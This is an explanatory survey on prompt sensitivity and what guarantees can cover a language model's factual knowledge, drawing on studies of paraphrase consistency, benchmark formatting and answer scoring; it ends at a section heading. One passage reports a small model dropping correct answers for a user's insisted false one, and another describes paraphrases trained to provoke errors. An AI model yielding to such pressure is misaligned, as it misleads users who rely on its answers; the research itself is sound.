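# Can anyone guarantee what a language model knows? Sensitivity to wording and settings, and the guarantees that remain

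## What it would mean to guarantee that a language model knows something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces a plausible continuation, which for common facts is usually the right answer. But a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same, and it may answer the identical question differently on a second run. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a model's output changes across prompts that ask for the same thing. This sensitivity makes it unclear what a guarantee that a model knows something would cover. That depends on what "guarantee" means and on what "knows" means, a word researchers use in at least three ways.

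### How a model arrives at an answer

The prompt is the full text that goes into the model, including instructions, question and formatting. The model breaks it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". A separate step then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time.

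Decoding settings determine how the program picks each token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often less probable tokens come up. Suppose that after a question about Australia's capital, a model assigns 70% probability to "Canberra" and 25% to "Sydney". Always taking the most probable token yields "Canberra", while drawing at those probabilities yields "Sydney" on about one run in four. So "the model's answer" means its answer to a particular prompt under particular decoding settings.

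A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers feed it passages and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that this training still affects performance on tasks with exactly one right answer, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate when the text was more probable.

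### The contrast with a database

A database keeps each fact in a definite place, and queries in a language such as SQL have fixed meanings. Two SQL queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database with the same columns. For example, a query for orders where the region is the US or the EU is equivalent to one where the region is the EU or the US, and we can tell this from the meaning of "or" without running an experiment.

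For less obvious pairs of queries, showing equivalence requires a proof. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) constructs such proofs in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematics. A proof covers every database with the stated columns. If two queries agree only because of a regularity in the data, such as the total always equalling quantity times price, the theorem includes that regularity as an explicit assumption. A single database on which the results differ disproves equivalence. Agreement on randomly generated databases is weaker evidence than a proof, because two queries that differ only in using "less than" or "less than or equal to" will agree until the data include a value exactly on the boundary.

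The design of a database guarantees consistency, measured as the share of variants (or pairs of variants) of a query that get the same answer, right or wrong. Correctness still depends on whoever entered the data, because rewording a query won't correct a wrong record or supply a missing one. When Razniewski, Yates and colleagues checked the public database Wikidata for *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021), it listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun's French citizenship but not his American one.

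Even the consistency of a language model has to be measured. Petroni and colleagues asked in 2019 whether such models could replace databases of facts. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model that has memorised "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" can also complete "Barack Obama is from". The small models they trained carried facts over to very similar wordings without further training. For less similar wordings, the models needed further training on 5 to 100 examples of the new wording.

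It is also impossible to look up a fact inside a language model as one would in a database. Razniewski and colleagues describe the difference as one between prediction and lookup. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, held no record of where Alan Turing was born and only gave "London" a confidence of 83%. It also completed "Alan Turing married" with a woman's name, whereas Wikidata states explicitly that he had no spouse. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) uses database terms to describe a model's parameters as a lossy, frozen view of the training data, in which no individual fact has an address.

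Connecting the model to a database removes only part of the problem, because the model still has to turn the user's question into SQL. Gadgil and colleagues built SeQLean because that translation may be wrong. In their simplest check, a model writes two differently worded translations, and the system tries to prove them equivalent. They count success only as strong evidence that both are right, since they have no formal statement of what the user's sentence means to check the translations against. Every claim about rewordings in English has the same limitation. Whether two prompts mean the same thing is a judgement, so a meaning-preserving variant has to be defined roughly as a changed prompt that a competent reader would say asks for the same answer.

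### The parts of a guarantee

In the technical sense, a guarantee is a proved statement that a language model meets a specification, with its assumptions and any probability of error stated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a general scheme for such guarantees, in which a verifier shows that a system satisfies a specification relative to a model of the world. For a factual question, the model of the world can be as simple as an answer key.

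The specification has to define which inputs it covers, which might be a single prompt, a list of twenty, or every rewording that some rule permits. It also has to define which outputs are acceptable, usually with an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a response is acceptable. A guarantee is only as reliable as its oracle. For example, a program that searches the response for the word "Canberra" would accept the wrong answer "Sydney, though many people think it is Canberra". The specification also has to define how to count abstention, where the model declines to answer instead of risking an error.

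A guarantee also needs a quantifier, which specifies how many of the covered inputs must produce acceptable outputs. A universal guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, while a statistical guarantee sets a minimum share of acceptable outputs over a stated prompt distribution, which is a rule for drawing prompts at random. Without that rule, "90% of prompts" has no meaning, because nothing fixes how often each kind of prompt occurs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

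A statistical guarantee also carries a confidence level, which readers easily mistake for the guaranteed rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for writing specifications, gives the example of a model that responds safely to at least 99% of prompts from a distribution designed to provoke harm. Because nobody can run all those prompts, the tester draws some independently, counts the safe responses and computes an interval for the true rate at, say, 95% confidence. The 99% is a claim about the model, while the 95% means that the method, repeated many times, would produce intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

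Finally, a guarantee depends on assumptions, typically that the draws were independent, that the oracle scores correctly, and that the model and decoding settings in use are the ones the tester examined. A verification method outputs a certificate, which consists of the bound and the conditions under which it holds. If the developer updates the model, the old certificate doesn't cover the new version unless someone proves that it still holds.

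Guarantees of this sort exist for language models. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that works through a model's possible responses and checks them against an oracle, leaving a response unresolved only if its individual probability is below a chosen tolerance. Chaudhary and colleagues apply the verifier to one prompt at a time. For each prompt, it can bound the probability the model places on bad responses, which repeated sampling could only estimate, but the bound does not automatically cover other wordings of the prompt.

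### Three meanings of "the model knows F"

Let F be a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In the weakest sense, "the model knows F" means that some prompt elicits F. Much research has relied on this standard. Petroni and colleagues gave models sentences with a blank ("The capital of Germany is __") and credited them with the fact if they filled it correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a single successful phrasing is enough under this test. The test is very easy to pass, because a prompt that contains the answer will usually elicit it, and random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. At a minimum, the standard must exclude prompts that give the answer away.

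A much stricter meaning is that every paraphrase of the prompt elicits F. Fierro and colleagues observe that a model may complete the sentence above with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with Hamburg, and they ask whether a model must get all the paraphrases right to know the fact. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar distinction by Yin and colleagues between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive knowledge.

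A still stricter definition draws on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is true belief but that a belief has to fit into a system of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues therefore require the model to also believe whatever follows from F, and nothing that contradicts it. When they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model did not know by this definition that platypuses are mammals. The same answers counted as knowledge under a looser definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, which requires only that the belief probably leads to correct and relevant predictions.

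The third meaning depends on the model's internal state, which must favour F, and not on its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to work out what to output. Murray Shanahan makes the best-known objection, that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means, since tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Their reply shows that such a representation is possible, but whether a given model has one is an empirical question. They set out criteria for answering it, and others have built measures.

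The choice between "every" and "a share" also arises inside the model. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) start from a philosophical definition under which a belief is stable only if it survives alongside every other proposition the believer does not reject. They replace "every" with a fraction because the strict version treats a belief that fails in one context the same as one that fails in nearly all of them.

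If every variant elicits F, then some prompt does. The internal meaning neither implies the other two nor follows from them. A model might represent F but fail to produce it under an awkward prompt, or produce F by a lucky guess without representing it. *Know2Guess* (2026) argues that, in practice, a single prompt confounds stored knowledge with the ability to follow instructions.

All three meanings leave out justification, which many people think knowledge requires. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 47% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition that requires justification. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly. A guarantee about answers will not settle that dispute, but it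 can at least specify exactly which answers it covers.

### One fact, twenty wordings

Suppose a tester asks a model to name the capital of Australia in 20 different wordings, none of which gives the answer away. She runs each wording once, always taking the most probable token. The model answers Canberra to 17 of them, Sydney to two and Melbourne to one.

| Claim | What the 20 answers establish |
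|---|---|
| Some prompt elicits the fact | Proved, by any one of the 17 |
| Every meaning-preserving variant elicits it | Refuted, by any one of the 3 |
| The model answered 17 of these 20 wordings correctly | Proved, for this run and these settings |
| It would answer at least 80% of all wordings correctly | Open |
| It would give the same 20 answers on a second run | Open |
| Its internal state favours Canberra | Open |

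The proof in the first row is very short, since one success is enough and more add nothing. The refutation in the second row is nearly as short, but a defender of the claim can object that the wording that produced "Melbourne" was not a fair variant. Sometimes that objection will be right. But if the tester decides what counts as a variant only after seeing the answers, no failure could ever refute the claim, so she has to set the rule beforehand.

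The 80% claim is still unsettled, for a different reason. Seventeen out of 20 is 85%, but that rate covers only the wordings she wrote herself. If she had drawn them independently from a stated distribution, she could compute a confidence interval for the rate over that distribution. Her list may overrepresent textbook phrasings compared with what people actually type.

Measuring consistency gives a different figure, 72%, because 137 of the 190 possible pairs of wordings got matching answers. In 136 of those pairs both answers were Canberra, and in one both were Sydney. The figure doesn't depend on which city is actually the capital.

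### What a failure rules out

Cases like this give some reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee what a model knows when its answers are sensitive to input. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) finds that methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge typically assume a fixed prompt, so their results may change with the wording. Chaudhary and colleagues go further and call local failures inevitable across very large input spaces. They conclude that practical certification has to be statistical, so some guarantees are still possible.

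The thesis conflates the claim that no guarantee has been proved with the claim that none can exist. The first describes the current state of research, and a later paper may overturn it. The second needs either a counterexample to the particular specification or a proof that nothing could meet it. For example, when SeQLean fails to prove two SQL queries equivalent, the queries may differ or the proof search may have been too weak, so the system also searches for a database on which they give different results. No program can prove every true equivalence between queries, because the general problem is undecidable, but Gadgil and colleagues still prove many of them.

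In the Australian example, the model answered Sydney to two wordings and Melbourne to a third. Those answers rule out a guarantee that this model, under these settings, answers Canberra to every wording in any set that includes those three. They don't rule out a guarantee about a single prompt, the rate of correct answers over a distribution, or every wording in a set that excludes the failures. The last of these may be easy to prove but of little use to a person who types one of the three.

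## The same fact asked in different words

The Canberra test is imaginary, but researchers have run similar tests on real models since 2019. Early tests used only one wording per fact, and researchers soon found that the choice of wording strongly affected the score.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called LAMA from facts with three parts: a subject (Dante), a relation (born in) and an object (Florence). For each relation they wrote one sentence by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", inserted the subject and left the object blank. The format suited the strongest model they tested, BERT, which Google released in 2018 and had trained to restore hidden words in the middle of a text. Most current models only predict what comes next. A fill-in-the-blank test can underestimate what such models recall,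 according to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024).

To score a fact, Petroni and colleagues had the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. The model got one point if the correct word ranked first and zero otherwise. They averaged the points within each relation and then across relations. On 41 relations from Wikidata, the smaller version of BERT scored 31.1% and the larger version 32.3%. The match had to be exact, so the larger BERT got no point for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" when the answer key had "dog".

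Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings worked better for some relations, so they argued that their results were a lower bound on what the models know. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound without changing the model. They took new prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and made others by translating existing prompts into German and back. They selected the best prompts using a set of facts separate from the test facts.

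Some tiny changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt about athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points. Choosing the best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's overall accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%. The paper's headline figure of 39.6% comes from averaging the log probabilities that BERT assigned under about 40 prompts per relation, with weights learned from the separate facts.

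Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that counts a fact as known if any of the prompts succeeds. That score is 52.6%, but nobody could achieve it in practice, because choosing the right prompt for each fact requires already knowing the answer.

### What the lower bound covers

The lower-bound argument is valid under the weakest definition of knowledge, in which a model knows a fact if at least one prompt elicits it, because trying more prompts can only add to the list of facts elicited. Under any stronger definition, the argument also depends on the assumption that the model's correct answers come from knowledge.

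Many of them may not. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on the same test, partly because more than half of the answers about people's native language are "French". Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter average, in which every distinct answer counts equally. On that average, the same program scores 2.2%, and the gain from combining prompts shrinks to about four points (from 22.8% to 26.6%). Petroni and colleagues had similarly warned about their own results that BERT might have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to occur together.

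A second weakness is that some of the new prompts express a different relation. For religion, the prompt "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion", but most people with a religion never converted to it. Another prompt that received substantial weight for this relation, "y tirthankara x", hints at the answer Jainism, because a tirthankara is a Jain teacher. In a more extreme case, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes work that raised BERT's score by placing relevant passages in the prompt, but if a passage states the answer, the score measures reading rather than recall.

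### Measuring agreement with ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) used wordings much closer to true paraphrases. Its ParaRel set has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, for example "Homeland premiered on __" and "Homeland originally aired on __". Experts checked every pattern, and graduate students who judged a sample of the pairs confirmed 95.5% as paraphrases.

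Elazar and colleagues measured consistency over all pairs of patterns for a fact, as in the Canberra example. They included only the 31 relations with a single correct object, because a model can name Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in the next without contradicting itself. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which uses a revised ParaRel, has the same restriction. In both studies the model could choose only among objects that occur in the data for that relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA.

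| | Correct in at least one wording | Correct in the original LAMA wording | Correct in every wording | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 65.7% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa-large (a later model of the same type) | 60.1% | 43.2% | 22.5% | 56.3% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.2% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 100% |

Adding more wordings can only raise the first column and lower the third. So BERT-large gives at least 65.7% of these facts in response to some wording, and at most 29.5% in response to every wording. The true share for every wording is probably lower still, because eight or nine patterns per relation don't cover all the ways to state a fact in English.

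The last row shows that a model can be consistent and still wrong. BERT-large gave "Microsoft" as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different wordings. Its answers about the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw changed with the wording. It correctly said he was born in Amsterdam, but also that he was "native to" Madagascar and a "Luxembourg-born person".

### Facts lost under paraphrase in newer models

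BERT is tiny by current standards and was not trained to answer questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, the latest from 2025, and allowed free-form answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human judges reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing. All the models ran with deterministic decoding, so random sampling of tokens could not explain a changed answer.

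Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Answers to individual questions varied much more. GPT-3.5 lost only two points of accuracy, but on 39.8% of the questions its responses did not all fall into the same category (correct, incorrect or not attempted).

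Some of these changes don't involve a correct answer. For 21.8% of the questions, GPT-3.5's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across wordings. It was correct on the original wording for 9.1% of questions, and its most common result was correct for 6.8%, so at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points involve a correct answer. In the rest, which is more than a quarter of the changes, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none. Those switches matter to someone who wants the model to abstain reliably, but they aren't evidence that the model lost a fact.

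In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated facts lost to rewording by using only questions that a model had already answered correctly. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors, and rewarded it only if a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original. GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions set. A single paraphrase caused an error on 9.9% of these questions, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model that had also supplied the feedback during training, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

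These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, since the generator was trained to find paraphrases that cause errors. They also depend heavily on the judge. If DeepSeek-V3 sometimes passes a paraphrase that subtly changes the question, training would reward the generator for producing such paraphrases, and the same judge decided which ones counted in the evaluation. Yu and colleagues report further analyses that suggest changed meaning is not the explanation. Even if the judge made some mistakes, it seems impossible to guarantee that GPT-5 would keep its correct answers under every equivalent rewording for a substantial share of those 5,437 questions.

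### Do methods for finding knowledge gaps agree with themselves?

A developer might accept that a model lacks some facts, as long as the system can detect the gap and decline to answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tests six methods of detecting such gaps on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method uses the probability of the model's answer, another asks the model to state its confidence, and a third trains a classifier on the model's internal activity. The fourth adds "none of the above" to the answer options, the fifth asks the model whether it needs more information, and the sixth asks it to check its own answer.

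They ran each method on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense), then repeated the run with small changes to the prompt: extra spaces, typing errors, shuffled answer options, and one solved example placed before the question. These changes don't reword the question and shouldn't affect what the model knows.

The main measure compares the questions that a method flags as gaps under the original prompt with those it flags under the changed prompt. Zhao and colleagues divided the number of questions flagged under both prompts by the number flagged under at least one. They did the same for the questions that the method accepted as known, and took the harmonic mean of the two ratios, which is high only if both are. For example, with extra spaces in the prompt, the "none of the above" method on Mistral-7B had an overlap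 of 0.92 for accepted questions but only 0.25 for flagged ones, for a combined score of 0.40. The method gave the same verdict on 93% of the questions, but mostly because it rarely flagged any.

On MMLU, changing the spacing, adding typing errors or shuffling the options gave combined scores from 0.27 to 0.86 across methods and three models. Adding a solved example gave scores from 0.04 to 0.97. The lowest score came from the method of asking the model whether it needs more information. The answer to that question in the example was "No", and the model probably copied it.

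The 0.97 belongs to the token-probability method on Mistral-7B, whose verdicts barely changed. But among the questions that the method accepted as known both times, the model gave the same answer to only 68%. Each question has one correct option, so for about a third of these questions, the method accepted at least one wrong answer as known.

Different methods also disagreed on the same prompt. On Mistral-7B, the "none of the above" method and the stated-confidence method reached the same verdict on 54% of MMLU questions and 7% of HellaSwag questions. Developers can fix one cause of the inconsistency. Several methods need a cut-off between "known" and "unknown", and the standard procedure sometimes set it as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Resetting such cut-offs to 0.5 raised one of the worst scores from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still poor. A larger model did not reliably help, and some methods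 were less consistent on the 70-billion-parameter model than on the small ones.

### What comes before the question

Text placed before the question can also change the answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes an early test that put a misleading word before sentences BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can __".

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added harmless sentences to questions. For example, before asking which EP Rosalía released in 2019, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with and without such additions and scored stability by how little the distribution of answers moved. More stable answers were more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one in about 82% of random pairings,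 averaged over 16 models, compared with 77% for a score that used paraphrases and 49% for the models' own stated confidence. Chance would give 50%. On high-school statistics questions the stability score reached only 60%, so it is far from a test of knowledge.

A conversation can disrupt a model's answers much more than a stray sentence can. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first required a model to answer a question correctly in two independent wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, asserted a specific false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, answered 313 questions correctly in both wordings, then adopted the false answer on 300 of them.

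For 46 of these failures from a separate run, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again after different conversation histories, keeping the final wording fixed. The model answered 16 of the 46 correctly after the full conversation, and 42 correctly after only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The other models showed no such difference after correction for the number of comparisons. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had also adopted the false answer on most of its questions, but returned to the correct one every time it was asked again in the same conversation.

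A user's false claim differs from a typing error because a confident contradiction gives a person some reason to reconsider. A specification therefore has to state whether it covers conversations in which the user makes false claims. If it does, a correct answer at the start of a conversation guarantees little about the answer at the end.

### Holding a fact or guessing it

Inconsistent answers alone are not enough to tell whether a model knows a fact. One possible inference is that the model never knew it. Faghih and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, treating a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge and retrieves it unreliably. Both inferences need more evidence.

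Suppose a model has no information about a topic and guesses, with an independent one-in-four chance of being right on each wording. Over five wordings, it will be right at least once 76% of the time and all five times 0.1% of the time. Suppose a second model has learned the facts but fails to produce each one on one wording in ten, again independently. It will be right on all five wordings only 59% of the time. Counting any success as knowledge therefore greatly overstates what the first model knows, while requiring success on every wording misses about two in five of the facts the second model has learned. Real guesses are rarely independent, and a model that always guesses the same common answer will look perfectly consistent.

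New wordings can help distinguish the two cases. If the first success was luck, accuracy on a new paraphrase should drop to the guessing rate. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that most first successes are not pure luck. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly, but it kept up to 60% of those correct answers under a paraphrase designed to break them. The true share is somewhat lower, because paraphrases the judge rejected could not count as failures.

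Educated guesses still survive rewording, because the clue is in the subject's name. A model might say that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome, and often be right. To detect this, testers can ask about other subjects with similar names, or remove from the test any facts that a name gives away. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test on a version of LAMA without such facts, and scores fell sharply, although combining prompts still helped.

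It also matters whether someone can extract the correct answer without already knowing it. The smaller BERT scored 31.1% with the hand-written prompts and 52.6% when success on any prompt counted, a gap of 21.5 points. Combining prompts using weights learned on other facts recovered 8.5 of those points, or about 40%. This part of the gap is better evidence that the model knows facts that a single wording misses, because the procedure had no access to the test answers. The other 60% could be hidden knowledge or luck. Faghih and colleagues likewise report that having a model paraphrase the question recovers some of the missing answers.

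Changing the format can help too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that small models failed several multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open-ended form. Open-ended questions are hard to answer correctly by chance, so these failures point to a problem with the format rather than a missing fact.

An answer that returns when the text that disturbed it is removed may still be a lucky guess, because with deterministic decoding a guess also tends to return once the prompt resembles the original again. Llama's recovery to 42 out of 46 does show that the conversation erased nothing, but that was already known, since talking to a model doesn't change its parameters. Requiring correct answers to two wordings at the start does more to exclude luck, because a model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would pass only about 6% of the time.

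Even if a fact passes all of these checks, the model might be reconstructing it from related clues each time. To rule that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states. Dutta and colleagues therefore limit their claim to accessibility. They call a fact accessible if the model produces an accepted answer to a specified question, after a specified history, under specified settings.

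## Benchmark questions reformatted and rewritten

Tests with paraphrased facts measure recall. Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and these cover reasoning and classification as well as recall. A benchmark puts each question in a template, which is the set of instructions and labels that every prompt shares. Researchers can change the template without changing the questions and measure how much the score changes.

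### Separators, spacing and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting. Their tool, FormatSpread, might start with a template such as `Passage: [text] || Answer: [blank]`. It can replace the colon with another separator, replace the bars with a line break, or change "Passage" to "PASSAGE". In multiple-choice questions, it can also number the options differently. A grammar defines the permitted changes in advance and excludes synonyms, so it would be hard to object that one of the formats asks a different question.

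Running every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread tries a sample of formats on small batches of questions. It uses half its budget to look for the best-scoring format, giving more questions to the formats that look promising, and the other half to look for the worst in the same way. The spread is the difference between the two scores.

Across 53 tasks with 10 formats each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on Meta's Llama-2-13B (2023). For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra worked examples in the prompt did not remove these differences.

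The format could change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% probability that another format reversed the result by at least two points. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so no choice of format was neutral.

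### Reworded instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write about 200 versions of each instruction, and an annotator discarded the roughly one in eight that were wrong or incoherent. For another 14 tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. They ran 20 models on these 39 tasks, for a total of 6.5 million instances.

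Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings of models under different wordings agree. It equals 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The model T0pp came first on one of the harder tasks under one wording and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, by 28% on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

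The T0pp example exaggerates the typical effect, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pair of wordings whose rankings agreed least. They also ran each wording on only 100 questions, so chance alone could move a score by several points. Even so, the differences between wordings were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

### The worst wording for each question

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of every query in a set of instruction-following tasks and scored the responses to all eleven versions. They then took the worst and best scores for each query and averaged each set across queries. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.23 on the original wordings, 9.38 on the worst and 54.86 on the best, a gap of 45.48 points between worst and best. The 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of 38.12 points, so the larger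 model was better on average but no more robust.

This gap is not comparable with a FormatSpread result, which is the difference in score between two formats, each applied to a whole task. A model could fail on exactly one of eleven wordings of every question, with the failures divided evenly among the wordings. It would score about 91% on each wording, so the spread between wordings would be close to zero. But its worst-wording score would be zero, because it fails on one wording of every question.

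Real models resemble this imaginary one to some extent. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all questions. The interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in per-question results, and over 70% on some tasks. Even if a developer finds the template with the highest average score, another template will work better for many questions.

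### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of letting it write a response. Others require the response to match an exact string. If a template leads the model to phrase a correct answer in an unexpected way, these methods can mark it wrong. The objection applies to both large studies above, because Sclar and colleagues ranked the options by probability and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on most of their tasks.

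Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using deterministic decoding. They scored the answers with the usual methods, then again with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

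Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 for the same models. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 still means considerable reshuffling. The judge made almost no difference on the mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

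The strongest evidence that some sensitivity is real comes from the same paper. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was correct. This share was 12% on SimpleQA and 48% on GPQA.

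Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied between templates because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but on 14% of the sampled questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. *SCORE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the much larger Llama-3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Over ten prompts, the model's accuracy stayed between 69.5% and 73.9%, while the consistency rate of its answers was 79.8%. The 8-billion-parameter version had a consistency rate of 47.9%.

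A scoring artefact can also be a real failure, depending on who uses the answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a diagnosis of a patient with COPD, a chronic lung disease, in a data format with a field named "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still gives the right diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". After a change of sentence structure, it diagnoses pulmonary edema instead. A doctor reading the responses would object only to the wrong diagnosis, but hospital software that looks for the "answer" field would fail on both. The oracle in a guarantee therefore has to match how people will use the output.

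The healthcare study, which used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, also shows how automatic rewording can change a question's meaning. It replaces medical terms with close matches from a synonym tool. Some replacements keep the meaning, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". But the study also lists "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, and a model could reasonably answer the altered question differently.

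Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording, like the models they grade. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts were less consistent across reworded instructions than across repeats of the same instructions, on all four tasks tested. After correction for the similarity of related models, the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features of wording, such as length or sentence structure, that would make different judges agree more, and found none that worked consistently. However, Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge from a second judge, and the human grading does not depend on either judge.

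Weak statistics can also make models appear more sensitive than they are. GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems and reported lower scores for all 25 models tested. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reanalysed 20 of those models, accounting for the fact that 50 variants of one problem are not independent, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. GSM-Symbolic is not a strict test of rewording, because changing the numbers changes the answer, but the same statistical error is easy to make with paraphrases.

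### Rewriting the logic of a question

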